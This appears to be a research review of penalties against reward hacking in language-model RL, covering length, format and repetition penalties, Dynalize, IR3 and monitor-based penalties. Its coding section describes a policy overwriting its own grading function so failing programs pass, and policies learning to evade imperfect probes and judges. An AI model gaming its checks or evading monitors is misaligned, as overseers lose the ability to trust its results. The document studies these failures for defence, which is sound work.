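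The penalty also falls on legitimate texts that repeat phrases. Suppose a proof has to check ten cases, and its lines read "if n = 1 then the sum is even", "if n = 2 then the sum is even", and so on. If we count words and symbols instead of tokens, the proof has 88 3-grams, of which 36 are distinct, so the penalty is 0.59. For a proof with four such cases it is only 0.47, so the penalty grows with the number of cases a proof has to cover. Tables repeat labels and units, and programs repeat variable names and whole lines of standard code. Longer texts also tend to reuse common phrases more, so the formula weakly penalises length too.

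In OmniVL-Guard, marking the forged part of an image perfectly earns 1 and a valid format earns 0.2, so a penalty of 0.59 applied by mistake would remove about half of the maximum reward. A forgery detector probably rarely outputs long proofs or programs, which would make the penalty safer there than in a general assistant. But Shen and colleagues' ablation tests concern other parts of their method, so they don't measure how much the penalty reduced looping or what side effects it had.

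### Format rules and correct answers

Developers often require a model to put its reasoning between tags and its final answer in a marked box, so that a program can find the answer. Without such rules, grading can go badly wrong. In one case from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model reached its 512-token limit before it got to the box, and the grading program took a number from the middle of the reasoning as its answer, which made the model look broken. With a higher token limit and strict answer extraction, the model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% before training.

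Enforcing a format with a large penalty can discourage correct answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared a reward for correctness alone with one that gave −1 to any answer without the required format. Many models can't follow the format reliably when training starts, so the penalty applied to many correct solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B, answers quickly became longer without becoming more accurate. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a milder rule that subtracted an amount between 0 and 1, so a correct but malformed answer lost some reward but still ended up above zero.

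Rewarding good format instead of penalising bad format also has risks. *What Broke & Why* describes a common failure in which the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a model answers questions about long videos and can take actions to look at selected frames. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to avoid these useful actions, because it could lose the whole reward by writing one incorrectly.

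A format reward can favour guessing over using actions. In an invented example, correct format and a correct answer each earn 1. A guess that is always well formatted and right 25% of the time averages 1.25. Using the actions leads to a format error, which earns nothing, half the time and to a correct answer in 60% of the remaining cases, so it averages 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. Without the format reward, guessing averages 0.25 and using the actions averages 0.30. *FrameThinker* dropped the format reward. The model still had a reason to write actions correctly, because a malformed action ended the attempt.

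The details of a rule also matter. *Ring-Zero* at first checked only the tags around the reasoning. The model appended endless garbled text after its answer, and its reward stagnated. A stricter rule, which also required answer tags and a proper stop, solved the problem. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tried to prevent the same fault by allowing fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, but this rule could make training collapse early and substantially reduce accuracy. One likely reason is that many good answers end with a sentence longer than 70 characters, so the limit penalises them, while requiring a stop does not.

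### A combined penalty for medical questions

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, penalised two shortcuts in multiple-choice medical questions. A model may state its answer inside the reasoning block without giving any reasons, or it may write its reasoning before the block, where it doesn't belong. Their reward is:

R = R_answer − 0.5 · P_early − 0.3 · P_before

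R_answer is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. A small language model turns the reasoning block into a vector, which is compared with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity is above a threshold, P_early equals that similarity. P_before is a fixed penalty that applies when more than a set number of words come before the reasoning block.

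These rules can penalise correct answers. One of the listed phrases, "We can conclude the answer is", is a good way to end an argument. The risk is probably greatest when the reasoning is sound but short, because the comparison uses the whole block. If such a block has a similarity of 0.7, its correct answer earns 0.65 instead of 1, which is still more than a wrong answer earns. Bin Tarek and Beheshti don't report how many correct answers lost reward, and their formula for R_answer doesn't cover a correct answer in the wrong format.

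They trained two models with three billion parameters each on 1,000 medical licensing questions from MedQA. They tested the models on 200 other MedQA questions and on 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, which the training did not cover. The hacking rate is the share of responses with either shortcut.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
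| Llama, untrained | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, untrained | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties seem to have helped Qwen, whose hacking rate fell by more than half on both tests without a loss of accuracy. Llama's results are poor. On MedQA it hacked less than the fine-tuned version but more than the untrained one, and on MMLU-Pro it was less accurate and hacked more than both. Bin Tarek and Beheshti suggest this is because MMLU-Pro requires broader knowledge. Chance could also explain it, since a difference of five points is only ten questions.

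Bin Tarek and Beheshti also measured hacking with the penalty's own detectors, so a policy that had learned to evade them would appear to have stopped hacking. When they varied the thresholds, the overall hacking rate was 13% without the penalties and 2% with them. Nearly all violations were text before the reasoning block. Early answers made up at most 1% of responses even without the penalties, so the similarity-based penalty had almost nothing to correct.

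In a survey, 15 people without clinical expertise preferred the penalised Llama model's response in 74 of 150 comparisons and the untrained model's in 25. This doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the penalised model had also been fine-tuned on the required format.

### What happens when rewards can't fall below zero

A developer can limit the damage from several penalties by setting a minimum reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, did this when they trained a model on a single competition problem whose answer is 117. A judging model looked for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. An answer of 117 earned 1, and the near miss 118 earned 0.6. The full reward was:

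R = max(0, credit − 0.3 if the reasoning loops − 0.5 if the answer has no box)

The loop penalty applied only when the final answer wasn't exactly right. The judging model checked whether the reasoning was circular. This method should wrongly flag fewer lists of similar cases than counting n-grams would.

The floor at zero removes some differences that training could use. An attempt that completes the first three steps earns 0.2 in credit. If it then loops, its total is −0.1, which the floor raises to 0. The next table compares this looping attempt with other attempts, all of which end with a boxed wrong answer other than 118.

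| Attempt | Reward without the floor | Reward with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct steps, no loop | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Four correct steps, then a loop | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Three correct steps, then a loop | −0.1 | 0 |
| No correct steps, then a loop | −0.3 | 0 |
| Quick guess | 0 | 0 |

With the floor, an attempt with three correct steps followed by a loop gets the same reward as a worthless attempt. In a group of attempts only from the last three rows, all the rewards are equal, so the signal for partial progress is lost. A missing box lowers the reward even more. A four-step attempt drops from 0.35 to 0, and an attempt with all five steps keeps only 0.1.

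Removing the floor would restore the difference in score between three correct steps and none, but would also make a quick guess score higher than the looping attempt with three correct steps. A smaller penalty avoids both problems. For example, subtracting 0.1 for a loop would leave that attempt with 0.1, more than the guess earns and less than the same steps earn without a loop.

The floor did not prevent learning in Clay and colleagues' experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training that rewarded only the exact answer, and 92.2% after training with partial credit and the penalties. But they trained and tested the model on the same problem, and they report no run without the floor.

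Another experiment used a more useful minimum reward. The model had to produce a given film quotation, and extra text reduced its reward, but a response that contained the quotation never earned less than 0.5. Failures earned 0, so every success stayed well above every failure. However, once the extra text takes up half of the token limit, further padding doesn't reduce the reward.

### Which penalties left accuracy intact

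The penalties that preserved accuracy mostly kept the reward for correct answers clearly above the reward for failures, and were weaker where good answers needed the penalised feature. Ling and colleagues compared their reward with an earlier method that measures each answer's length relative to other answers to the same question. That method penalises length as heavily on hard questions as on easy ones and can reduce the reward for a long correct answer almost to zero. On the larger model, both methods shortened GSM8K answers to about 220 tokens, but AIME accuracy was 55.7% with Ling and colleagues' reward and 48.7% with the earlier method.

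A length penalty can reduce accuracy even when the reward always ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Ling and colleagues' reward kept that ranking at every penalty strength, but accuracy still collapsed at α = 10. On easy questions, most groups contain only correct answers, so length alone determines which ones are favoured. Training then keeps favouring shorter answers after the padding has gone, and starts to remove reasoning that the model needs on other questions.

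The effect of a length penalty also depends on which parts of an answer it discourages. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a penalty on the whole answer shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average but reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9%. Applying the same fixed penalty to every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4%. The paper's method, which divides it unevenly, matched that with substantially shorter reasoning.

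Another approach is to reduce the penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by a power of the solve rate, the share of attempts at the problem that succeed. If the power is 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves one time in five gets a fifth of the usual penalty. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a similar method that adjusts the penalty during training as the model's accuracy changes. This addresses the conflict that *PACE* identified, since easy problems can have a strong penalty without removing the incentive to solve hard ones. The drawback is that padding in correct answers to hard problems is also penalised less. *Apriel-Reasoner* limits this padding by always applying the full penalty to answers that reach the maximum length without finishing.

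## Can penalties be written while training runs?

Rules about length, repetition and format catch only the shortcuts that a developer thought of in advance. *CARE* (2026) recommends that developers who reward written criteria update them as new hacks emerge. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to penalties in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their method, Dynalize, uses a language model to read the policy's outputs during training and write penalties for the bad habits it finds. In counselling and creative writing, the resulting policies did better on outside benchmarks than policies trained on a reward model alone. However, language models did all the judging, and Baldo and colleagues didn't measure how often the penalties hit good replies, even though several penalties describe things that good counsellors do.

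### How Dynalize writes a penalty

Neither task has an answer key, so the main reward comes from a reward model. The one for counselling learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the one for creative writing from people's choices between stories. At each of 200 training steps, the policy writes 16 rollouts for each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, the list of penalties can change:

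1. A large language model, the proposer, receives 32 rollouts from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups. It also sees their scores, whether the reward model alone would reinforce them, and the current penalties.
2. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It must find examples in at least two groups.
3. A second check discards any proposal that repeats an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list.
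4. A smaller model, the judge, checks every new rollout against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

The proposer works in the background, so training continues with the old list until the new one is ready. The reward is:

R′ = R − 0.5 × number of active penalties that the rollout triggers

If reply A scores d points higher than reply B, this kind of reward model predicts that a psychologist would prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 62% for d = 0.5. To earn the same reward as an unpenalised reply, a reply with one 0.5-point penalty therefore has to be good enough that the model predicts a psychologist would prefer it 62% of the time. With four penalties, the figure is 88%.

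Baldo and colleagues use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weight isn't rescaled from group to group. They used a weight of 0.5 for both tasks, although the two reward models' scores may have different spreads, and they report no runs with other weights.

The proposer's instructions give good replies some protection by calling for narrow descriptions that a normal, high-quality reply wouldn't match, and for an empty list rather than a penalty on real quality. But the proposer looks for features of high-scoring replies, which include whatever the psychologists rightly preferred. The scores can't distinguish those features from the bad habits, so the result depends on what the proposer treats as good counselling, and when it is wrong, its penalty overrides the psychologists' judgement.

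### What the penalties gained

Baldo and colleagues tested the counselling policy on MindEval, in which a model talks to 50 simulated patients and a judging model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. For creative writing they used EQ-Bench, in which a judging model scores 96 stories and the result is rescaled to 100.

| | MindEval, reward model alone | MindEval, Dynalize | EQ-Bench, reward model alone | EQ-Bench, Dynalize |
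|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's own score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. A developer could respond by stopping early and keeping the best checkpoint, which takes no extra work. Dynalize's average scores late in training were still higher than that checkpoint's, by 0.15 on MindEval and 1.9 on EQ-Bench. Dynalize's scores also fell after their peak, but by less than half as much as those of the policies trained on the reward model alone.

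One model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the results. Two other models rated the same counselling conversations and found advantages of 0.46 and 0.64, compared with 0.45 in the table. This makes it unlikely that GLM 5.2 simply favoured a policy shaped by its own penalties. But no clinicians rated the conversations, and only GLM 5.2 judged the stories. Baldo and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so the effect of chance is unknown.

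The penalties mainly improved style. About half of the late gain on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. That score rose from 2.52 to 3.66. Clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73, which was just 0.07 higher than the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone.

A simpler penalty might have achieved some of this. Added length appears in the descriptions of 12 of the 20 counselling penalties, and the policy trained on the reward model alone wrote longer replies. Baldo and colleagues didn't compare Dynalize with an ordinary length penalty, or with a fixed list of penalties written before training.

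### When everyone gets the same opening

When Baldo and colleagues trained the policy on the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. "Okay" is a perfectly good way to start a single reply, but a client who kept hearing it would soon recognise a template. By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. In creative writing, the share of reasoning passages that named the prompts' source, an online writing forum, grew from 1% to 59%.

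With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until step 47, when a penalty on filler openings such as "Okay, so" and "Nice." was added. Some delay is unavoidable because, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, criteria that change during training adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced.

The harm comes from how often the policy uses the opening, but the judge receives only one reply and the conversation before it, so it can't apply a rule such as "start no more than one reply in twenty this way". Each flagged reply loses 0.5 whether 60% of replies begin with "Okay" or only 2% do.

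Suppose a client asks to stop for the day, and the policy answers, "Okay, let's leave it there." If the judge treats "Okay" as filler, the reply has to score 0.5 higher than the same reply without it to break even. One word will rarely make that much difference, so training would remove proper uses along with excessive ones. The penalty applies only to filler that adds "no clinical value", so the judge may not penalize this reply, but Baldo and colleagues don't report how often it makes such exceptions.

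Step 5 doesn't protect legitimate uses either. It removes a penalty only when no sampled rollout triggers it, so a habit with legitimate uses stays penalised until those uses also disappear from a sample. Once the penalty is removed, the habit can return. In creative writing, the proposer added a penalty on excessive length at training step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

A developer could instead count how often a habit appears in the whole batch of 512 rollouts, and penalise it only above a chosen rate. With a limit of 5%, about 25 replies in each batch could begin with "Okay" without being penalised. Baldo and colleagues haven't tried this.

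### Penalties on ordinary counselling

Several penalties cover techniques a counsellor might use for good reasons. The reasons in the table are illustrations, not cases from the experiment.

| Penalised behaviour | Added at step | Possible good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the client's words for three or more sentences before a question | 30 | To check a complicated account |
| Turning to the future when the client spoke about the present or recent past | 72 | To prepare for a difficult event the next day |
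| Introducing an observation with "tell me if this misses the mark" | 87 | To invite the client to correct a guess |
| Offering two or more options | 97 | To let the client choose what to discuss |
| Explaining at length why a technique works | 162 | To help the client decide whether to try it |

The first penalty targets excessive restatement but allows a short one. The penalty on options has no such allowance and applies whenever the reply offers labelled choices and asks the client to pick one.

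One pair of replies shows what the Dynalize policy may have lost. A client said irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone produced a long reply with three small things to try at a family brunch that morning. The Dynalize policy replied with only a question about what the moment had looked like. The question is easier to answer and sounds more natural, but it leaves the client without a plan for the brunch. The penalties on options, future planning and detailed instructions would all discourage the longer reply.

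Overlapping penalties can make this worse. Five of the 20 concern explanations of why an exercise works or why a topic matters, even though the second check should remove duplicates. When two of the five are active, the same explanation can lose 1 point instead of 0.5.

By the end of training on the reward model alone, over 90% of replies triggered at least one of the 20 penalties, and the average reply triggered more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. But the judge used in training also counted the penalties, so, as with Bin Tarek and Beheshti's detectors, the count would also fall if the model learned to evade the judge.

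*Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judging model from a different family grade the same responses as the training judge, and counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. The same comparison could give a rough false-flag rate for each penalty, though clinicians would still have to decide whether the penalised behaviour was bad counselling.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

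Baldo and colleagues tested whether the policy hacked the reward model only because it wrote one reply at a time. They let it write up to four replies to a simulated client, and the reward model scored each reply in light of the earlier ones. The reward model could now detect when the policy repeated itself, but without penalties the MindEval score still rose and then fell. With Dynalize the score stayed high, and the proposer again wrote penalties for stacked questions and lists of options.

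The penalty rule in this experiment fits the problem poorly. Baldo and colleagues subtract each penalty once per conversation, however many replies trigger it. A conversation with one "Okay" therefore loses as much reward as a conversation with four, although only the repetition is annoying. All the replies in a conversation also share one advantage, so a single flagged reply can make three good ones less probable.

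Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling rollouts to the original 30,000 training examples. Each new pair had a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and a reply that triggered at least one. The new reward model was 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.5% for the old one, and a policy trained on it alone hacked it too.

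They conclude that a policy will find new exploits after developers correct the old ones. Some of the 15 penalties from the Dynalize run with the new reward model support this. One targets extremely short replies such as "Night.", which the policy may have adopted because the new reward model learned from earlier penalties that mostly discouraged length. But at least six of the 15 cover familiar habits, such as stacked questions, lists of options and restating the client's words. The retraining apparently failed to remove some of the old biases, so this run doesn't show what would happen after a successful correction.

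### Penalty weights that adjust themselves

Dynalize keeps its weight at 0.5 throughout training, even when a habit has become rare. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, propose a weight that rises and falls with the amount of hacking. Their method repairs a model already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It uses samples from the model before and after that training and doesn't need access to the original reward model.

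Beigi and colleagues first infer what the training rewarded. They show a scoring network one response from the trained model and four from the original model, and teach it to give the trained model's response the highest score. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activations down into a small number of active features, to write the score as a sum:

R = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c

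Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i in a response, ωᵢ is how much reward it adds per unit of strength, and c is a constant. To find the features behind hacking, Beigi and colleagues use about 100–500 responses known to be hacks. They flag a feature if it adds reward on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. The flagged features make up the hacking part of the reward, R_hack, and the others the clean part, R_clean. In a test on length bias, they flagged 22 features linked to verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

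A developer can then train on R_clean alone, or subtract a fixed multiple of R_hack from it. The third option maximises R_clean while keeping the average of R_hack at or below a limit ε, typically 10–20% of its original level. After each measurement, the penalty weight λ changes as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (average R_hack − ε))

The constant α sets how fast λ changes. In an invented example with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.15, an average R_hack of 1 raises λ by 0.085 per update. If the average later falls to 0.05, each update lowers λ by 0.01 until λ reaches zero.

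A limit on the average suits habits like "Okay" better than a fixed penalty because it leaves room for some uses. Training then favours the uses that add the most clean reward. The penalty's weight also falls once hacking is rare, whereas a fixed penalty would keep discouraging legitimate work.

Legitimate responses can still raise the penalty if they contain the flagged features. Suppose many users ask for long reports, and these alone keep the average R_hack at 0.2. If the limit is 0.15, λ rises at every update until the policy starts to shorten reports that should be long. Conversely, if the policy finds a hack that none of the flagged features captures, R_hack falls and the penalty weakens, although hacking continues. Beigi and colleagues say that the constraint guarantees a limit on hacking once training settles, but the guarantee covers only the hacking that their features measure.

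The results come from three tests. The first uses a known reward model in place of the true reward and measures the gap by subtracting that model's reward from the proxy reward. The second compares the quality of answers of equal length. The third counts refusals of harmless and harmful requests.

| Training | True reward | Gap | Wins at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
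|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Fixed penalty on hacking part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |

Most of the improvement came from removing the hacking part from the reward, and penalising it added less. The fixed and self-adjusting penalties performed about equally well, so the main practical benefit of the self-adjusting weight is that developers don't have to choose λ by hand, though they must still choose the limit ε.

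The refusal test is the most useful for detecting side effects because a refusal can be right or wrong depending on the request. The flagged features included refusal templates and safety phrases, so the penalty could easily have made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusals of harmful requests did not fall, while wrong refusals fell by almost two thirds. There is no equivalent test for the caveats and lists that the length-bias features cover, though readers may need some of them.

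Beigi and colleagues also say that their repairs keep the model's capabilities within 3% of the original. The only benchmark scores they give are for models trained on the whole inferred reward, including the hacking part. These models averaged 53.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 42.4% on grade-school mathematics, while the models they imitated averaged 54.1% and 42.7%. The scores show that the inferred reward is a good copy, but they don't measure how penalising part of it affects capabilities.

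IR3 also can't replace Dynalize for shortcuts that nobody foresaw, because it needs examples of the hack before it can find the features responsible.

### Side effects that developers report

Dynalize's penalties are negative rubrics, written criteria that a good answer should not meet. Other developers include such criteria in rewards that consist entirely of rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls them pitfalls and recommends them for frequent or high-risk errors. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to do research with web searches, was updating its rubrics during training before Dynalize. *DR Tulu* keeps adding negative rules for the hacks it detects, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

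A result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good argument for negative rules. A trained model beat its original version when strong judging models applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised verbosity, factual drift and irrelevance.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used negative rules to train its model Kimi K2. One rule forbids the model to open with praise for the user or the question. Another forbids it to explain why its own response is good. Both are meant to prevent reward hacking, but the developers warn that the rules also discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", so the model may sound too certain when the evidence is unclear. They add that a preference for one clear answer may discourage caution on complex questions.

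Neither published rule mentions expressions of doubt. The model that applies them may be treating self-criticism as a form of self-assessment, or the published wording may be incomplete. Either way, a rule against self-praise now discourages admitting uncertainty, which readers often need. Kimi K2 itself acts as the judge and can weigh most rules against other considerations, which may reduce the effect. The developers give no figures for how often the model overstates its certainty.

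Dynalize's penalties on hedged observations and hedged questions carry the same risk.

Training a model to write rubrics can also make the rubrics too strict. In *C2* (2026), the number of over-constrained rubrics rose from 10 out of 80 (12.5%) to 15 out of 80 (18.8%) after such training, though chance could explain the increase. *C2* attributes it to training for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones more sharply. Dynalize's proposer isn't trained this way, but it is also instructed to propose features that separate high-scoring replies from low-scoring ones.

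The instructions in *AMARIS* (2026), another system that revises rubrics during training, are meant to limit such damage. They cap the total weight of the criteria, forbid several criteria for the same behaviour, and warn that drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well. Dynalize checks for duplicates but sets no limit on the total penalty. If all 20 counselling penalties were active at once, a reply that triggered every one would lose 10 points, and the average reply from the policy trained without penalties would lose more than 2, which is enough to outweigh a strong preference from the psychologists.

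## What happens when detected cheating is penalised?

Researchers can measure the side effects of a penalty more easily in programming than in counselling, because they can keep a set of tests out of the reward and use them to measure hacking and coding skill separately. In such experiments, penalties stopped almost all hacking when the detector was perfect. With realistic detectors, results ranged from no hacking to hacking in most runs, and coding skill often suffered.

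### A policy that could replace its own grader

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. They deliberately left a loophole. The prompt named the function that would grade the program, and if the model wrote its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one. A program that passed the grading function earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5.

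A rollout counted as a hack if its program passed the policy's own grading function but failed the real tests. The untrained model hacked, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers, so the behaviour had to come from training. Wong and colleagues used GRPO for 200 steps of 256 rollouts each, and ran each condition three times with different random seeds.

Without intervention, the policy found the loophole in every run, usually within 80–100 steps. After training, it hacked in 79% of its answers to new problems. In another 14%, it replaced the grader even though its program was correct. A control policy trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked.

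Wong and colleagues then compared a penalty with screening, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. The penalty was 3 points, equal to the reward for a correct program. They also tested inoculation prompting.

### With a perfect detector

The perfect detector used the results of the real tests. With it, the hacking rate was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole.

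The penalty's success is not very surprising, because the detector caught every hack and flagged nothing else. A caught hack earned 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure earned for its format, so the policy was in effect training on the true reward. A developer with such a detector could grade programs by the real tests and wouldn't need a penalty.

By the same reasoning, coding skill should only have matched the control policy's, but it was higher. Wong and colleagues suggest that policies may try similar tricks even where there is no loophole, or that hacking goes together with poor reasoning. The difference could also be due to chance, because their significance test averages the three runs and then compares scores problem by problem, which doesn't account for differences between training runs.

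A little hacking persisted under screening because some correct programs also replaced the grader. These programs didn't count as hacks under the definition, so they stayed in the update and earned the full reward. Training therefore reinforced replacing the grader, which also led to some hacks. The penalty counteracted this by lowering the reward whenever a wrong program replaced the grader.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to a detector

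Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect detectors by reversing some of the perfect detector's verdicts at random, lowering its accuracy to 90% or 70%. They also built two realistic detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier of a model's internal activations, trained on answers from policies that had already learned to hack. The other was a judging model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each program.

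| Detector | Accuracy during training | Hacking after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | about 0% |
| Random errors | 90% | 15% on average, with one failed run |
| Probe | 80% | 0% |
| Judging model | about 50% | no run above 20% |

The probe beat a more accurate detector. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may have picked up early signs of hacking. Another likely reason is that accuracy combines two kinds of error with different effects. Missed hacks weaken the penalty's deterrent effect, while false flags mostly harm honest work.

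In the runs with the probe penalty, at most three of roughly 51,000 rollouts were hacks, so almost all of the probe's errors must have been false flags. Its 80% accuracy therefore means that it flagged about one honest rollout in five. It may still have caught nearly every hack, whereas the detector with 90% accuracy was designed to miss one in ten.

The judging model raised even more false flags. It caught roughly 85–95% of hacks but classified only half of all rollouts correctly, so it must have flagged at least half of those that weren't hacks. Some of these flags were useful because they caught attempts to replace the grader, which a developer would also want to discourage. On a set of answers collected before training, the judge was 67% accurate at identifying hacks, but 84% accurate if these attempts counted as well. The rest of the false flags were harmful, since policies trained with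 the judge were significantly worse at programming than those trained with the probe or the perfect detector.

The random errors probably understate this harm because they fall equally on every kind of honest program, whereas a real detector's false flags tend to cluster on certain kinds. For example, good programmers often write tests for their own code, and a judge that mistakes these tests for tampering would train the policy to stop writing them.

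### Penalties compared with screening

More accurate detectors led to better coding under both methods. The correlation between accuracy and coding performance was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At equal accuracy, screening kept about 2.3 percentage points more performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.3. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO spreading a penalty over the whole rollout, including the good parts of a wrongly flagged program.

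Screening protected less against hacking. Each method was run three times with each of five detectors, and hacking ended above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the penalty's advantage is uncertain. With the judging model, however, two of the three screening runs failed and none of the penalty runs did.

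False flags can also make screening fail. When screening removes more than half of the rollouts, a few missed hacks make up a large part of what remains. Correct programs are rare on hard problems, so the missed hacks also have some of the highest rewards in the update. Wong and colleagues saw hacking take over within a few steps this way.

### The run in which the penalty was too small

The failed penalty run used the detector with 90% accuracy. After about 50 steps, a few hacks escaped the detector and earned the full 3.5 points, which was enough for training to reinforce hacking. By about step 100, hacks made up roughly 20% of rollouts. With so many hacks, their average reward was close to its expected value:

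0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earned 0.5, so hacking was still the better choice on problems the policy couldn't solve. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average reward for hacks to −0.1. They did not test this penalty, and they warn that a larger one would also more strongly discourage honest programs that the detector flags by mistake.

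Their calculation can be extended to include those false flags. If honest work succeeds with probability s and the detector wrongly flags 10% of it, the average reward for honest work is 0.5 + 3s − 0.1 × penalty.

| Behaviour | Average reward, penalty of 3 | Average reward, penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Honest work, never succeeds | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Honest work, succeeds 20% of the time | 0.8 | 0.7 |
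| Honest work, succeeds 50% of the time | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The untrained model solved the training problems in about 20% of its attempts. A penalty of 3 was therefore at the threshold for an average problem and too small for harder ones. A penalty of 4 would have been enough even for problems the policy never solved, and by this estimate it would have reduced the reward for honest work by only 0.1 points on average. A correct program that the detector flags would lose more, earning −0.5 instead of 0.5.

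These averages don't determine how a single run ends. With the 70% detector, a hack earns 1.4 points on average and honest work at a 20% success rate earns 0.2, yet hacking ended at or below 20% in all three penalty runs. Training can reinforce hacks only after the policy has sampled some that escape the penalty, and it may not sample enough of them in 200 steps.

### More runs and less specialised detectors

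Results from only three runs per condition depend a lot on chance. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) returned to the coding task with ten runs per condition and 400 steps per run. This time, policies still hacked in most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty. Policies trained with the judge penalty ended up slightly better at coding than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe penalty slightly worse. Both were much worse than policies trained without the loophole.

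The two probes were trained on different data, which may explain why the new one failed despite the earlier result of 0%. The 2025 probe was trained on answers containing the hacks it was meant to find. The new probe was trained only on unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy, which is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know in advance what the policy will exploit. On answers from the coding task, the new probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the other answers.

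With such a probe, a penalty of 3 is much too small. A hack earns 3.5 − 0.51 × 3 = 1.97 points on average, while honest work earns about 1.26 if the policy solves about 35% of problems, as it did when hacking took hold. By the threshold formula, the penalty needed to exceed 4.7 points.

Policies also sometimes learn to evade imperfect detectors. Penalties give them a direct incentive to do this, so Wong and colleagues now recommend using probes for screening instead of penalties.

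Specialised probes still did well. Wong and colleagues trained one on answers from three runs that had learned to hack. When they repeated those runs with the probe penalty, none hacked, and the penalty also suppressed hacking in seven new runs. But these runs included easier problems, which reduce hacking by themselves because the policy earns more reward for honest work before it finds the hack. Without any detector, all ten runs hacked on the hardest set of problems, compared with 60% on the easiest.

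Coding skill suffered less when the judging model was stronger. Four judges were about equally accurate before training, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the weaker Qwen3 235B.

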